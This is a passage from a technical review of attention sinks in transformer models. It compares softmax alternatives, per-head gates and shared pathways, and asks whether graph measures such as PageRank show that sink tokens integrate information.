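A token with a zero value vector, like the one Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested in their diffusion models, affects a head's output only by adding a term to the softmax denominator. A model can therefore include the term without the token. Other designs put a gate on each head or drop the rule that attention weights must add up to one. All of these designs can be used to test what the sink is for. If the first token no longer receives much attention and the model works as well as before, the hub was only one way to do its job.

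### An extra term in the softmax

In 2023, Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator, a design now known as "off-by-one" attention:

A_ij = e^{z_ij} / (1 + Σ_k e^{z_ik})

Here z_ij is token i's score for token j. The weights now add up to less than one, and if all the scores are very negative, all the weights are close to zero.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two language models in which every head learns the size of the extra term. Fu and colleagues write this design as

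A_ij = e^{z_ij} / (e^b + Σ_k e^{z_ik})

where b is the learned number. With b = 0, it is the same as Miller's version. Suppose we remove the marker from the toy head and set b to 1.95, the marker's old score for "sleep". "Sleep" still gives 0.2 of its attention to "cats" and 0.1 to itself, and the output is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.57). The other 0.7 goes to no token at all, so the hub is gone from the graph but the output has hardly changed.

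The extra term acts as the same kind of implicit gate as a sink with a zero value, except that b is constant, while a sink token's score depends on the query of the token attending to it. The term is also available everywhere in the text. In half of gpt-oss's layers, tokens can attend only within a 128-token window, so most tokens in a long text couldn't use the first token as a sink there.

Fu and colleagues' attention maps show no first-token sink in models with this design. OpenAI doesn't compare gpt-oss with a version that lacks the term, so evidence of the term's effect on performance has to come from other experiments. Gu and colleagues ran a close equivalent of that comparison in their models of about 60 million parameters. They gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and tried various value vectors with it. In a control, they added a learned vector to each head's output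 without adding a key.

| Addition to each head | Sink rate, extra key | Sink rate, first token | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 3.73 |
| Key with a value of zero | 73% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Key with a learned value | 73% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Key with a fixed value of length 20 | 1.5% | 26% | 3.71 |
| Learned vector without a key | – | 18% | 3.73 |

An extra key with a zero value completely replaces the first token as the sink, and far more heads use it than used the first token. If the key has a long value vector that the model can't change, most heads use the first token instead, whose value they can make short. Adding a vector to every output doesn't displace the sink either. These small models therefore seem to need a place to put attention more than they need a fixed signal. Larger models may also learn to use such a signal, as Qwen3-8B appears to.

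### Attention without normalisation

Gu and colleagues also removed the denominator altogether. They replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others:

o_i = Σ_j σ(z_ij) v_j

If a token's scores for three tokens are all −5, softmax gives each of them a third of the attention, just as it would if the scores were all 5. Sigmoid attention turns each score of −5 into a weight of about 0.007, so the head adds almost nothing.

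Gu and colleagues measured sinks in these models by rescaling the weights afterwards to add up to one. The sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the prediction error improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they instead divided the sigmoid weights by their sum during training, the sink rate was 30%. The two sigmoid models differ only in that division, so the comparison is good evidence that normalisation causes the sink.

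The result also holds for models with a billion parameters, where the sink rate fell from 45% to 2.5%. The error rose from 3.07 to 3.10, which increases perplexity by about 3%, so removing the sink this way may make the model slightly worse. Long texts are also a difficulty because the sigmoid weights add up across tokens. If 6,300 tokens each had a score of −5, their weights would sum to 42, so the scores have to be lower in longer texts for the head to stay off.

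### A gate on each head

The most direct replacement for the sink is an explicit switch that lets a head leave a token unchanged. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) aims to store a model's activations as 8-bit integers, which is difficult when a few are extremely large. It traces these outliers to heads that learn to leave a token unchanged. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart to bring some weights closer to zero.

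They proposed two remedies. One stretches the softmax weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside:

A_ij = clip((ζ − γ) softmax(z_i)_j + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes −0.045 and is cut to zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens therefore outputs nothing. The other remedy adds a gate to the attention output. In BERT, the language model OPT and vision transformers, both methods made the outliers much smaller while performance stayed the same or improved.

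Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates on a larger scale. Their best design multiplies each head's output, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1:

o′_i = σ(x_i W) ⊙ o_i

Here x_i is the normalised residual stream of the attending token, and each head has its own learned matrix W. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. A simpler design uses a single number per head.

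Each version of the 15-billion-parameter model, which uses about 2.5 billion parameters for any one token, was trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8% |
| One number per output entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8% |
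| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 | 60.1% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1% |
| On value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 | 59.0% |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the attending token, and it can close. On average, the best gate lets through only 12% of the output. A gate on the value vectors fails because it can't turn a head off for one attending token while leaving it on for another, which is the same limitation Ran-Milo's proof relies on.

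Removing the sink doesn't seem to be the main reason these models predict better. The gate that never falls below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact but provides about half the improvement in perplexity. The shared gate provides about 85% of the improvement, even though 30% of attention stays on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to nonlinearity. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices act as a single matrix, and a gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions.

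The difference is larger in long texts. Qiu and colleagues tested models on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks. At 32,000 tokens, the length of the longest texts used in training, the models scored 79.5 without a gate and 79.8 with one. Qiu and colleagues then extended the models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes the rotary position encoding, and the ungated model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. They suspect that changing the encoding disrupts the attention scores that a sink depends on, whereas the gate doesn't use those scores. This would explain why the sink did no visible harm before the extension.

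### Designs in current models

By 2026, large language models used several of these designs. The table follows Fu and colleagues, except for Kimi K3, which Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) describe in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

| Attention design | Models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2, Qwen3 |
| Learned term in the denominator | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 |
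| Gate on each head | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 |
| Gated attention in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 | Kimi K3 |

The redesigned models still have inactive heads. Fu and colleagues averaged the implicit or explicit gate of every head in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next. In all three, some heads were consistently active while many others had nearly closed gates. When they trained smaller models from scratch, the imbalance between heads grew during training in every design, including the two that no longer concentrate attention on the first token.

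Kimi K3's linear layers depart further from standard attention. Each layer keeps a matrix of fixed size that every token updates and reads, instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. These layers have no softmax weights and therefore no sink in the usual sense. An attention graph of Kimi K3 can cover only the other 24 layers, about a quarter of the model.

#### The million-token question

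In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues tested four models with about a million parameters each on texts of up to 768 tokens, although their paper's title suggests a comparison at the million tokens that Kimi K3 accepts. At 96 tokens, the first token's share of attention was 31.6% without a gate and 26.1% with one. The ungated figure is the average of three training runs that gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so the difference of 5.5 points could easily be chance.

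The gate also stayed mostly open, letting through 69% of the output on average, compared with 12% in Qiu and colleagues' model. Training lasted only 1,500 steps, which may have been too few for the gate to learn to close. The two models that imitated Kimi K3's mixture of layers did no better than guessing on the test task, so they provide little evidence about the real model.

In the ungated model, the first token's share of attention was smaller in longer text, but larger relative to an even share. It received 12.6% of the attention at 768 tokens, less than half its share at 96. Rizwan and colleagues calculate a rise from 30 to 97 times an even share, but they ignore the causal mask. With the mask, the rise is from about 7 to 16 times.

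For Kimi K3, they have published only a test plan. They will count the sink as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length up to a million tokens, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length. They found no earlier measurements of sinks at a million tokens, so it is still unknown whether gates keep the first token's share low at that length.

### A shared pathway outside attention

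A gate replaces the no-op, but it doesn't give a head another way to send the same update to many tokens. Fesser and colleagues built a separate pathway for this in a vision transformer. In each layer, it first combines all the tokens into one vector g:

g = Σ_j π_j W_V x_j, where π = softmax(w · x_1, …, w · x_n)

The learned vector w determines how much each token contributes. Every token then receives a copy of g, scaled by its own gate γ_i, in addition to the usual attention output:

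x_i′ = x_i + o_i + γ_i W_O g

Because g isn't a token, no token can attend to it, and it doesn't appear in the attention graph. If we drew it as a node, it would have information edges to and from every token, which would make it an integration hub. It collects and distributes information within one layer, which no token can do.

The model doesn't have to use the pathway, so Fesser and colleagues added a term to the training error that penalizes attention updates shared by all tokens. The penalty is the squared length of the average update divided by the average squared length of the updates. If two tokens receive (3, 0) and (1, 0), the average update is (2, 0), which has squared length 4. The average squared length of the two updates is 5, so the penalty is 4/5.

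Four models were trained on ImageNet for 50 epochs without labels. The table gives the average number of sinks per image, grouped by the length of the sinks' value vectors. The ADE20K and VOC12 scores measure how well a simple classifier labels each pixel from the model's patch vectors. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast-like sinks | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
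| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate removed the no-op sinks but led to many more broadcast-like ones, about half of them on the class token. Adding the pathway and penalty cut these by 86%. The model with the pathway and penalty but no gate had the fewest sinks and did worst on all three tests, so a low number of sinks is not a sign of a better model.

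Fesser and colleagues counted sinks in 368 heads per image, so even 3.80 sinks amounts to only about 1% of the heads. The fall in no-op sinks depends on the definition, because under a stricter one the standard model already had at most 0.02 per image. But the rise in broadcast-like sinks appears under every definition they tried.

The pathway's effect is harder to determine because each model was trained only once, and the two with the pathway started with much larger weights on their attention and feed-forward outputs. None of the vision models had the penalty without the pathway, so the penalty alone might have removed most of the broadcast-like sinks. It might also have lowered the third model's accuracy.

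In a separate experiment, Fesser and colleagues compared gates and registers more reliably by training three models of each kind for 100 epochs. On ADE20K, the standard models averaged 0.166, those with a gate 0.186, those with registers 0.187, and those with both 0.200. Gates and registers seem to help in partly different ways, which fits the idea that turning a head off and sharing information are separate functions.

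The pathway's effect is clearer in the small task where a model must add one token's content to all the others. When Fesser and colleagues added the pathway without the penalty, the most-attended token still received 91% of the attention in the second layer. With the penalty, the highest share was 6% in both layers, close to the 3% each token would receive if attention were spread evenly. The error was 0.144 instead of 0.140. Replacing g with the vector from another list then changed the output in nearly the right direction for that list's content (cosine similarity 0.89).

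In a simpler version, where every token receives g in full, the pathway took 65% of its input from the source token on average. One token still supplied most of what the others received, but the attention graph no longer showed this. Two models can therefore do similar computations even if only one has an obvious hub in its attention graph.

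## What graph measures show, and whether a hub means integration

Neuroscientists have good reasons to link hubs with integration. A bird that bends a wire into a hook to reach food has to combine what it knows about bending things with what it knows about using tools. In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, Shanahan (2012) proposes that brains can do this because information converges on a small core of well-connected regions and spreads out from it again. His 2010 book had already developed this idea from global workspace theory, which attributes consciousness and flexible thinking to a system that integrates information and broadcasts it across the brain. *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, an overview of this work, places the prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the hippocampal formation in the human core. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*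 describes a similar core of five interconnected hubs in the pigeon, whose brain has a very different layout.

A related idea is the *rich club*, which Harriger and colleagues define as a group of hubs with more links among themselves than their degrees alone would predict. Van den Heuvel and Sporns described one in the human brain in 2011. According to the review *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, it includes the thalamus, hippocampus and precuneus, and about 69% of all paths in the network involve its members. In simulations, weakening the links between these hubs was especially damaging to the network's efficiency.

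A region can be a hub without connecting different parts of the brain. *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* sorted 90 regions by how much traffic they control within their own module (a group of closely linked regions) and by how widely their links spread over other modules. Fifteen regions controlled much of the traffic within their module, but only three of them also linked to many other modules. Of the 12 hubs for the brain as a whole, 11 had links to many other modules. Power and colleagues warned in 2013 that, in a network of regions with correlated activity, a high degree may only mean that a region belongs to a large module.

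Researchers therefore often combine degree with the participation coefficient, usually defined as

P_i = 1 − Σ_s (k_is / k_i)²

Here k_i is the number of links that node i has, and k_is is the number that lead to module s. The participation coefficient is 0 if all the links stay in one module and 0.75 if they spread evenly over four. *Subgenual anterior cingulate cortex controls sadness-induced modulations* counts a region as a connector hub only if its degree is at least one standard deviation above the mean and its participation coefficient is above the mean. It treats such a region only as a candidate for mediating between subnetworks.

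An attention sink can easily meet both conditions. Suppose we treat four paragraphs of equal length as modules, and the first token of the text receives about the same attention from each. Its participation coefficient is close to 0.75, the highest possible with four modules. The coefficient ignores direction, so it is high even though the first token of a causal model can't receive information from any of the paragraphs. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks* distinguishes convergent from divergent hubs in the human core, and found more divergent ones. The first token of a causal model would be a purely divergent hub.

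### Where a random walk ends

Counting the attention a token receives treats all attention as equal, even though attention from an important token might matter more. Google's PageRank handles the same problem for web pages by modeling a surfer who clicks on links at random. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a single attention head. A walker at token i moves to token j with probability A_ij, and a token's *TokenRank* is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

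They tested the measure on vision models without a causal mask. With a mask, the result is the same for every head. The walker can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token, and it can't return to a token it has left. Softmax gives every earlier token some weight, so the walker eventually leaves every token except the first, which gives all its attention to itself. Because A is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Only the first token's entry is 1, so the only stationary distribution puts all its weight on that token. Lee notes that commute time, the expected number of steps from one node to another and back, is undefined for causal graphs for a similar reason.

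The walk is also quick. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the expected number of steps from token T to the first token is

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1))

For the thousandth token, this is about 8.5 steps. The head in this example has no sink at all.

PageRank avoids dead ends by adding random jumps, and Erel and colleagues use the same correction where a head needs it:

A′ = αA + (1 − α) / n

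With probability 1 − α, the walker jumps to any of the n tokens. The table shows the first token's share under three attention patterns in a five-token text, with α set to 0.85, a common choice for web pages.

| Attention pattern | Attention received | PageRank with jumps | PageRank without jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every later token gives 0.8 to the first | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Even over all allowed positions | 46% | 74% | 100% |
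| Every later token attends only to the one before it | 40% | 74% | 100% |

Only the first pattern has a sink. Attention received clearly separates it from the other two, PageRank with jumps separates it much less clearly, and PageRank without jumps doesn't separate it at all. PageRank is therefore worse than attention received for finding sinks in a causal model, because it mostly reflects the causal mask.

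Methods that combine several layers have the same weakness. Abnar and Zuidema's method keeps half of every token's weight on the token itself, which doubles the expected number of steps to the first token. If every head spread its attention evenly, a walk from the thousandth token would take about 17 layers on average to reach the first. In a model with 32 layers, most of the weight would therefore still end up on the first token.

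Gladia Research Group's *Attention sinks from the graph perspective*, a 2025 blog post, argues that this drift helps explain why sinks exist. Multiplying a causal attention matrix by itself moves weight towards the first column. Gradients follow the same paths backwards during training, which would favour paths to early tokens. The post concludes that sinks are a sign of healthy communication between tokens and that a model without them should perform worse.

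The drift is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because every causal model has it and newly initialised models have no sinks. Qiu and colleagues' gated models gave the first token only about 5% of their attention under the same mask, and they predicted text better than the model with a strong sink. The post does describe its setting as highly simplified.

#### TokenRank in vision models

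TokenRank is more useful without a mask. Erel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish ten kinds of object from attention maps alone. For DINOv2, accuracy was 93.3% with TokenRank and 91.3% with attention received. For the image model CLIP, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

They also removed each head's highest-ranked tokens by zeroing their columns in the attention matrix. Accuracy fell somewhat faster than when they ranked tokens by attention received. They excluded the class token and the registers from this test because removing them made performance drop massively. That drop could come from losing either a fixed signal or content.

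Erel and colleagues define a second ranking in which the walker moves from a token to those that attend to it, the direction in which information flows. In a model without a mask, an integration hub should rank high in both rankings, because many tokens read it and information accumulates in it. With a causal mask and no jumps, the second ranking always gives the entire score to the last token.

### One sink, several graphs

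The pattern in the table's first row also shows how much graph measures depend on how we draw the graph. Tokens 1 to 4 each give 0.8 of their attention to token 0. Suppose they spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other positions the mask allows, including their own.

If we ignore direction and keep only edges of at least 0.5, the graph is a star with token 0 in the middle. Four pairs of tokens are one step apart and six pairs are two steps apart, so the mean path length is

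(4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 1.6

Every path between two other tokens runs through token 0. Sporns and colleagues look for regions that lie on many of the shortest paths, and by that standard token 0 is as central as a node can be.

With information edges, by contrast, four edges lead out of token 0 and none leads into it from another token. The table compares the two graphs. Efficiency is the average of one divided by the distance between two tokens, counting pairs with no path between them as zero.

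| Measure | Direction ignored | Information edges |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a path | 10 of 10 | 4 of 20 |
| Pairs of other tokens connected through token 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The second column has 20 pairs because a path from token 1 to token 2 is different from one in the opposite direction. Both graphs come from the same attention weights.

The threshold also removes all six weak links among tokens 1 to 4, such as the 0.05 that token 4 gives to token 3. These are the only links that can carry content between those tokens.

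A simulated attack would be misleading too. Removing token 0 from the star disconnects the other tokens, but in the model, softmax would redistribute the attention it received, making every remaining link five times as strong. Token 4 would give 0.25 of its attention to token 3 instead of 0.05. Damage to a brain's hub doesn't automatically strengthen all the other connections this way, so the analogy with attacks on a rich club fails here.

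Weighting each edge by the length of the value vector changes the graph again. If the sink's value vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 1, token 4 receives 0.04 from the sink and 0.05 from each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. In total, the sink sends 0.16 to later tokens, while token 1 sends about 0.22, so the sink is no longer the main hub.

If the sink's value vector also had length 1, the sink would send 3.2 and the graph would again be a star centred on it. Still, no edge would carry information into the sink.

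### What published attention graphs measure

Two studies of BERT show how a graph with a sink can be informative even if the sink contains no information. Both keep BERT's special tokens as nodes and discard edge direction for much of their analysis.

Perez and Reinauer trained a classifier to recognise grammatical sentences from the attention graphs of a fine-tuned BERT model. They merged each pair of weights by taking the maximum, minimum, mean or product, and also tested directed graphs on one dataset. Accuracy there was 82.6% with the directed graphs and 83.0% with the maximum, so discarding direction did not reduce accuracy. In one version, graphs from the two best heads gave 82.1%, compared with 81.2% for all 144 heads.

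The best heads sent most of their attention to the separator. Perez and Reinauer take this as evidence that attending to the separator carries useful information and isn't only a no-op. But their classifier uses how strongly each word attends to the separator, which depends on the word's own query. Suppose a head attends to verbs, and to the separator when no verb matches the query. Those attention weights could reveal a lot about the sentence even though the separator passes on no information. The result is compatible with the no-op account.

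*Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) uses an even simpler feature. For each head, it is 1 minus the average edge weight in the loop-free set of edges that connects all tokens with the greatest total weight. If a head attends mainly to the separator, these edges form a star around it, and the feature essentially measures how weak the sink is. In the five-token example, it would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

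A classifier using only this number for each head of an untuned English BERT reached a correlation of 0.34 with the correct judgements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A classifier using the model's own sentence vector reached 0.04. The gain may not come from sinks, because not all heads form stars. Cherniavskii and colleagues also count strongly connected components, which are sets of tokens that can all reach one another along directed edges. That count can vary in BERT, but in a causal model every token is its own component.

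#### A graph of contributions

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a language model's final answer to trace which internal features contributed to each word the model wrote. It then merges the traces from many texts into one directed graph. The graph's edges come from these traces rather than from attention weights, and each node is a token at a particular layer, such as the period at layer 22.

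In a test of the traces, the models reproduced their original answers more often when given only the tokens that a trace had identified as contributing than when given only tokens chosen by attention. On arithmetic problems, choosing tokens by attention worked about as well as choosing them at random. This is good evidence that an attention graph can miss what an answer depends on.

Spaces, periods and the word "the" are among the tokens with the most incoming edges in the merged graphs. Periods and "the" also rank high by PageRank. In Qwen3-0.6B, Dai and colleagues found that these tokens mostly gather information in the middle layers, around layer 15, and influence the next steps of reasoning after layer 25, which is the order required for an integration hub.

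They then set single nodes to zero. Zeroing one of the ten highest-ranked nodes changed Qwen3-0.6B's answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the next ten. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 28% and 25%. In one case, zeroing "the" at layer 20 made a model switch from English to Chinese halfway through an answer. In another, zeroing the period at layer 25 corrected a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

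A hub in this graph may not integrate much information. The graph merges all occurrences of a token, so a period can accumulate edges from hundreds of sentences even if each individual period gathers information from only a few words. The tokens with the most incoming edges are also among the most common in English, so their edge counts may partly reflect frequency.

The other problem is that the nodes with the greatest effect may be in the last layer, where no other token can attend to their output. They were spaces at layer 27 of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32, so both are in the last layer if the numbering starts at zero. Muting them would then disrupt only the prediction of the word after the space, which can easily derail an answer but doesn't involve broadcasting.

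### Prominent tokens that a model barely uses

Graph language models offer an unusually direct test of whether prominent tokens carry important information. They convert part of a network, such as papers that cite each other, into tokens and give these to a language model along with a written question. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined two such models, LLaGA and TEA-GLM, and defined a sink as a graph token with massive activations, whether or not it received much attention.

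In LLaGA, the two most prominent sinks were always padding tokens, which fill empty places when a paper has too few neighbours. The token for the paper in question was never a sink. In TEA-GLM, which has only five graph tokens, the sinks were mostly the first two, but the other three often received more attention. Large activations are therefore not a reliable sign of high attention in this setting.

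Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then removed either the two most prominent sinks or two randomly chosen graph tokens that weren't sinks. The table shows how often the models assigned papers from three collections to the right subject.

| Model and collection | All tokens | Without two top sinks | Without two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.5% |
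| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7% | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Removing the sinks made almost no difference, while removing ordinary tokens lowered scores by 3 to 12 points in four of the six cases. The other two cases, both with TEA-GLM, are weak evidence about sinks, because the model seems to perform almost as well without the ordinary tokens too. The contrast was also weaker when the models predicted links between papers. On PubMed, removing the sinks lowered TEA-GLM's score by 1.7 points, compared with 0.9 for removing two other tokens.

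The padding tokens behave much like a no-op sink. LLaGA gave them more attention when a paper had fewer real neighbours. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed all the sinks, new ones appeared throughout LLaGA's graph tokens, as if the model could use almost any of them as a sink. New sinks rarely formed in TEA-GLM.

These results don't transfer directly to ordinary attention sinks, because those are defined differently. But they show that a token can stand out inside a model and still contribute less to the answer than a randomly chosen neighbour.

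### Four tests for an integration hub

A graph can identify candidates, but showing that a sink integrates information takes experiments on what it contains and what other tokens do with it. Four tests together would be convincing:

1. *The sink's state depends on the input.* Its value vector in a given head should change when the text or image changes.
2. *It draws on many sources.* Changing any one of many other tokens should change the sink's value vector in a later layer.
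3. *It has many readers.* Its contribution to many other tokens should be large after weighting by the value vector, since attention alone isn't enough.
4. *Swapping its content has the matching effect.* With the value vector from another input, the other tokens should move towards what that input implies. A change in an arbitrary direction could just mean that the swap disrupted the model.

A token can pass some of these tests and fail the rest. The last token of a prompt draws on the whole text, but no other token attends to it until the model generates more text. A small model by Fesser and colleagues adds one token's content to all the others. The sink in its second layer passes every test except the one for drawing on many sources.

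The table applies the tests to sinks in larger models. The column for readers is based mainly on attention, so it overrates sinks with short value vectors.

| Sink | Depends on input | Many sources | Many readers | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS at the start of a causal model | No | No | Yes | None possible |
| First word in a model without BOS | On that word only | No | Yes | Unknown |
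| BOS in the robot model π0.5 | Very little | Unknown | Yes | Almost none |
| Separators in BERT | Probably little | Probably few | Yes | Unknown |
| Delimiters in causal models | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
| Outlier patches in DINOv2 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Small |
| Registers in DINOv2 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unknown |
| Sinks in diffusion language models | Probably | Possibly | Yes | Unknown |
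| BOS with its mask lifted, in *BOS Summary* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

In an ordinary causal model, the mask prevents both BOS and the first word from collecting information from later tokens, so neither can integrate the sequence. The evidence that BERT's separators don't integrate information is weaker. They attend mostly to separators in the heads where they are sinks, but they could still collect information from other tokens in other heads.

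No sink that arises in ordinary training has passed all four tests. The outlier patches in DINOv2 come closest, because they contain information from elsewhere in the image. They emerge before the middle of the network, so many later layers could read them. Some of the sinks in those layers also have value vectors of normal length.

The main evidence against sinks integrating information is that swapping a sink's value vector with one from another image had little effect. But Fesser and colleagues measured how much the patch representations changed overall. A small change in the right direction could matter for recognising an object and barely affect that total. It would be more informative to insert the sink value vectors from a picture of a dog into a picture of a car, then check whether a classifier rated the other patches as more dog-like.

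In language models, the evidence for integration is strongest for delimiters. The probe results and SepLLM's accuracy suggest that delimiters store some content from the text before them, and Dai and colleagues' graphs suggest that periods gather information first and influence the output later. These findings are not decisive, but together they make integration a serious possibility for some delimiters.

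*BOS Summary* shows that BOS can collect content from the whole prompt once the mask is removed, but it doesn't show whether the other tokens use that content.

A simple swap experiment for delimiters would use two texts that differ in one word, such as "The door is locked." and "The door is open.", each followed by a question about whether someone can get in. It would exchange only the value vectors of the two periods, in the layers after they have had time to collect information. If the model's answers shift towards those for the other text, later tokens get at least some of the content from the period. If the answers don't shift, later tokens probably get it directly from the words, however much attention the period receives.
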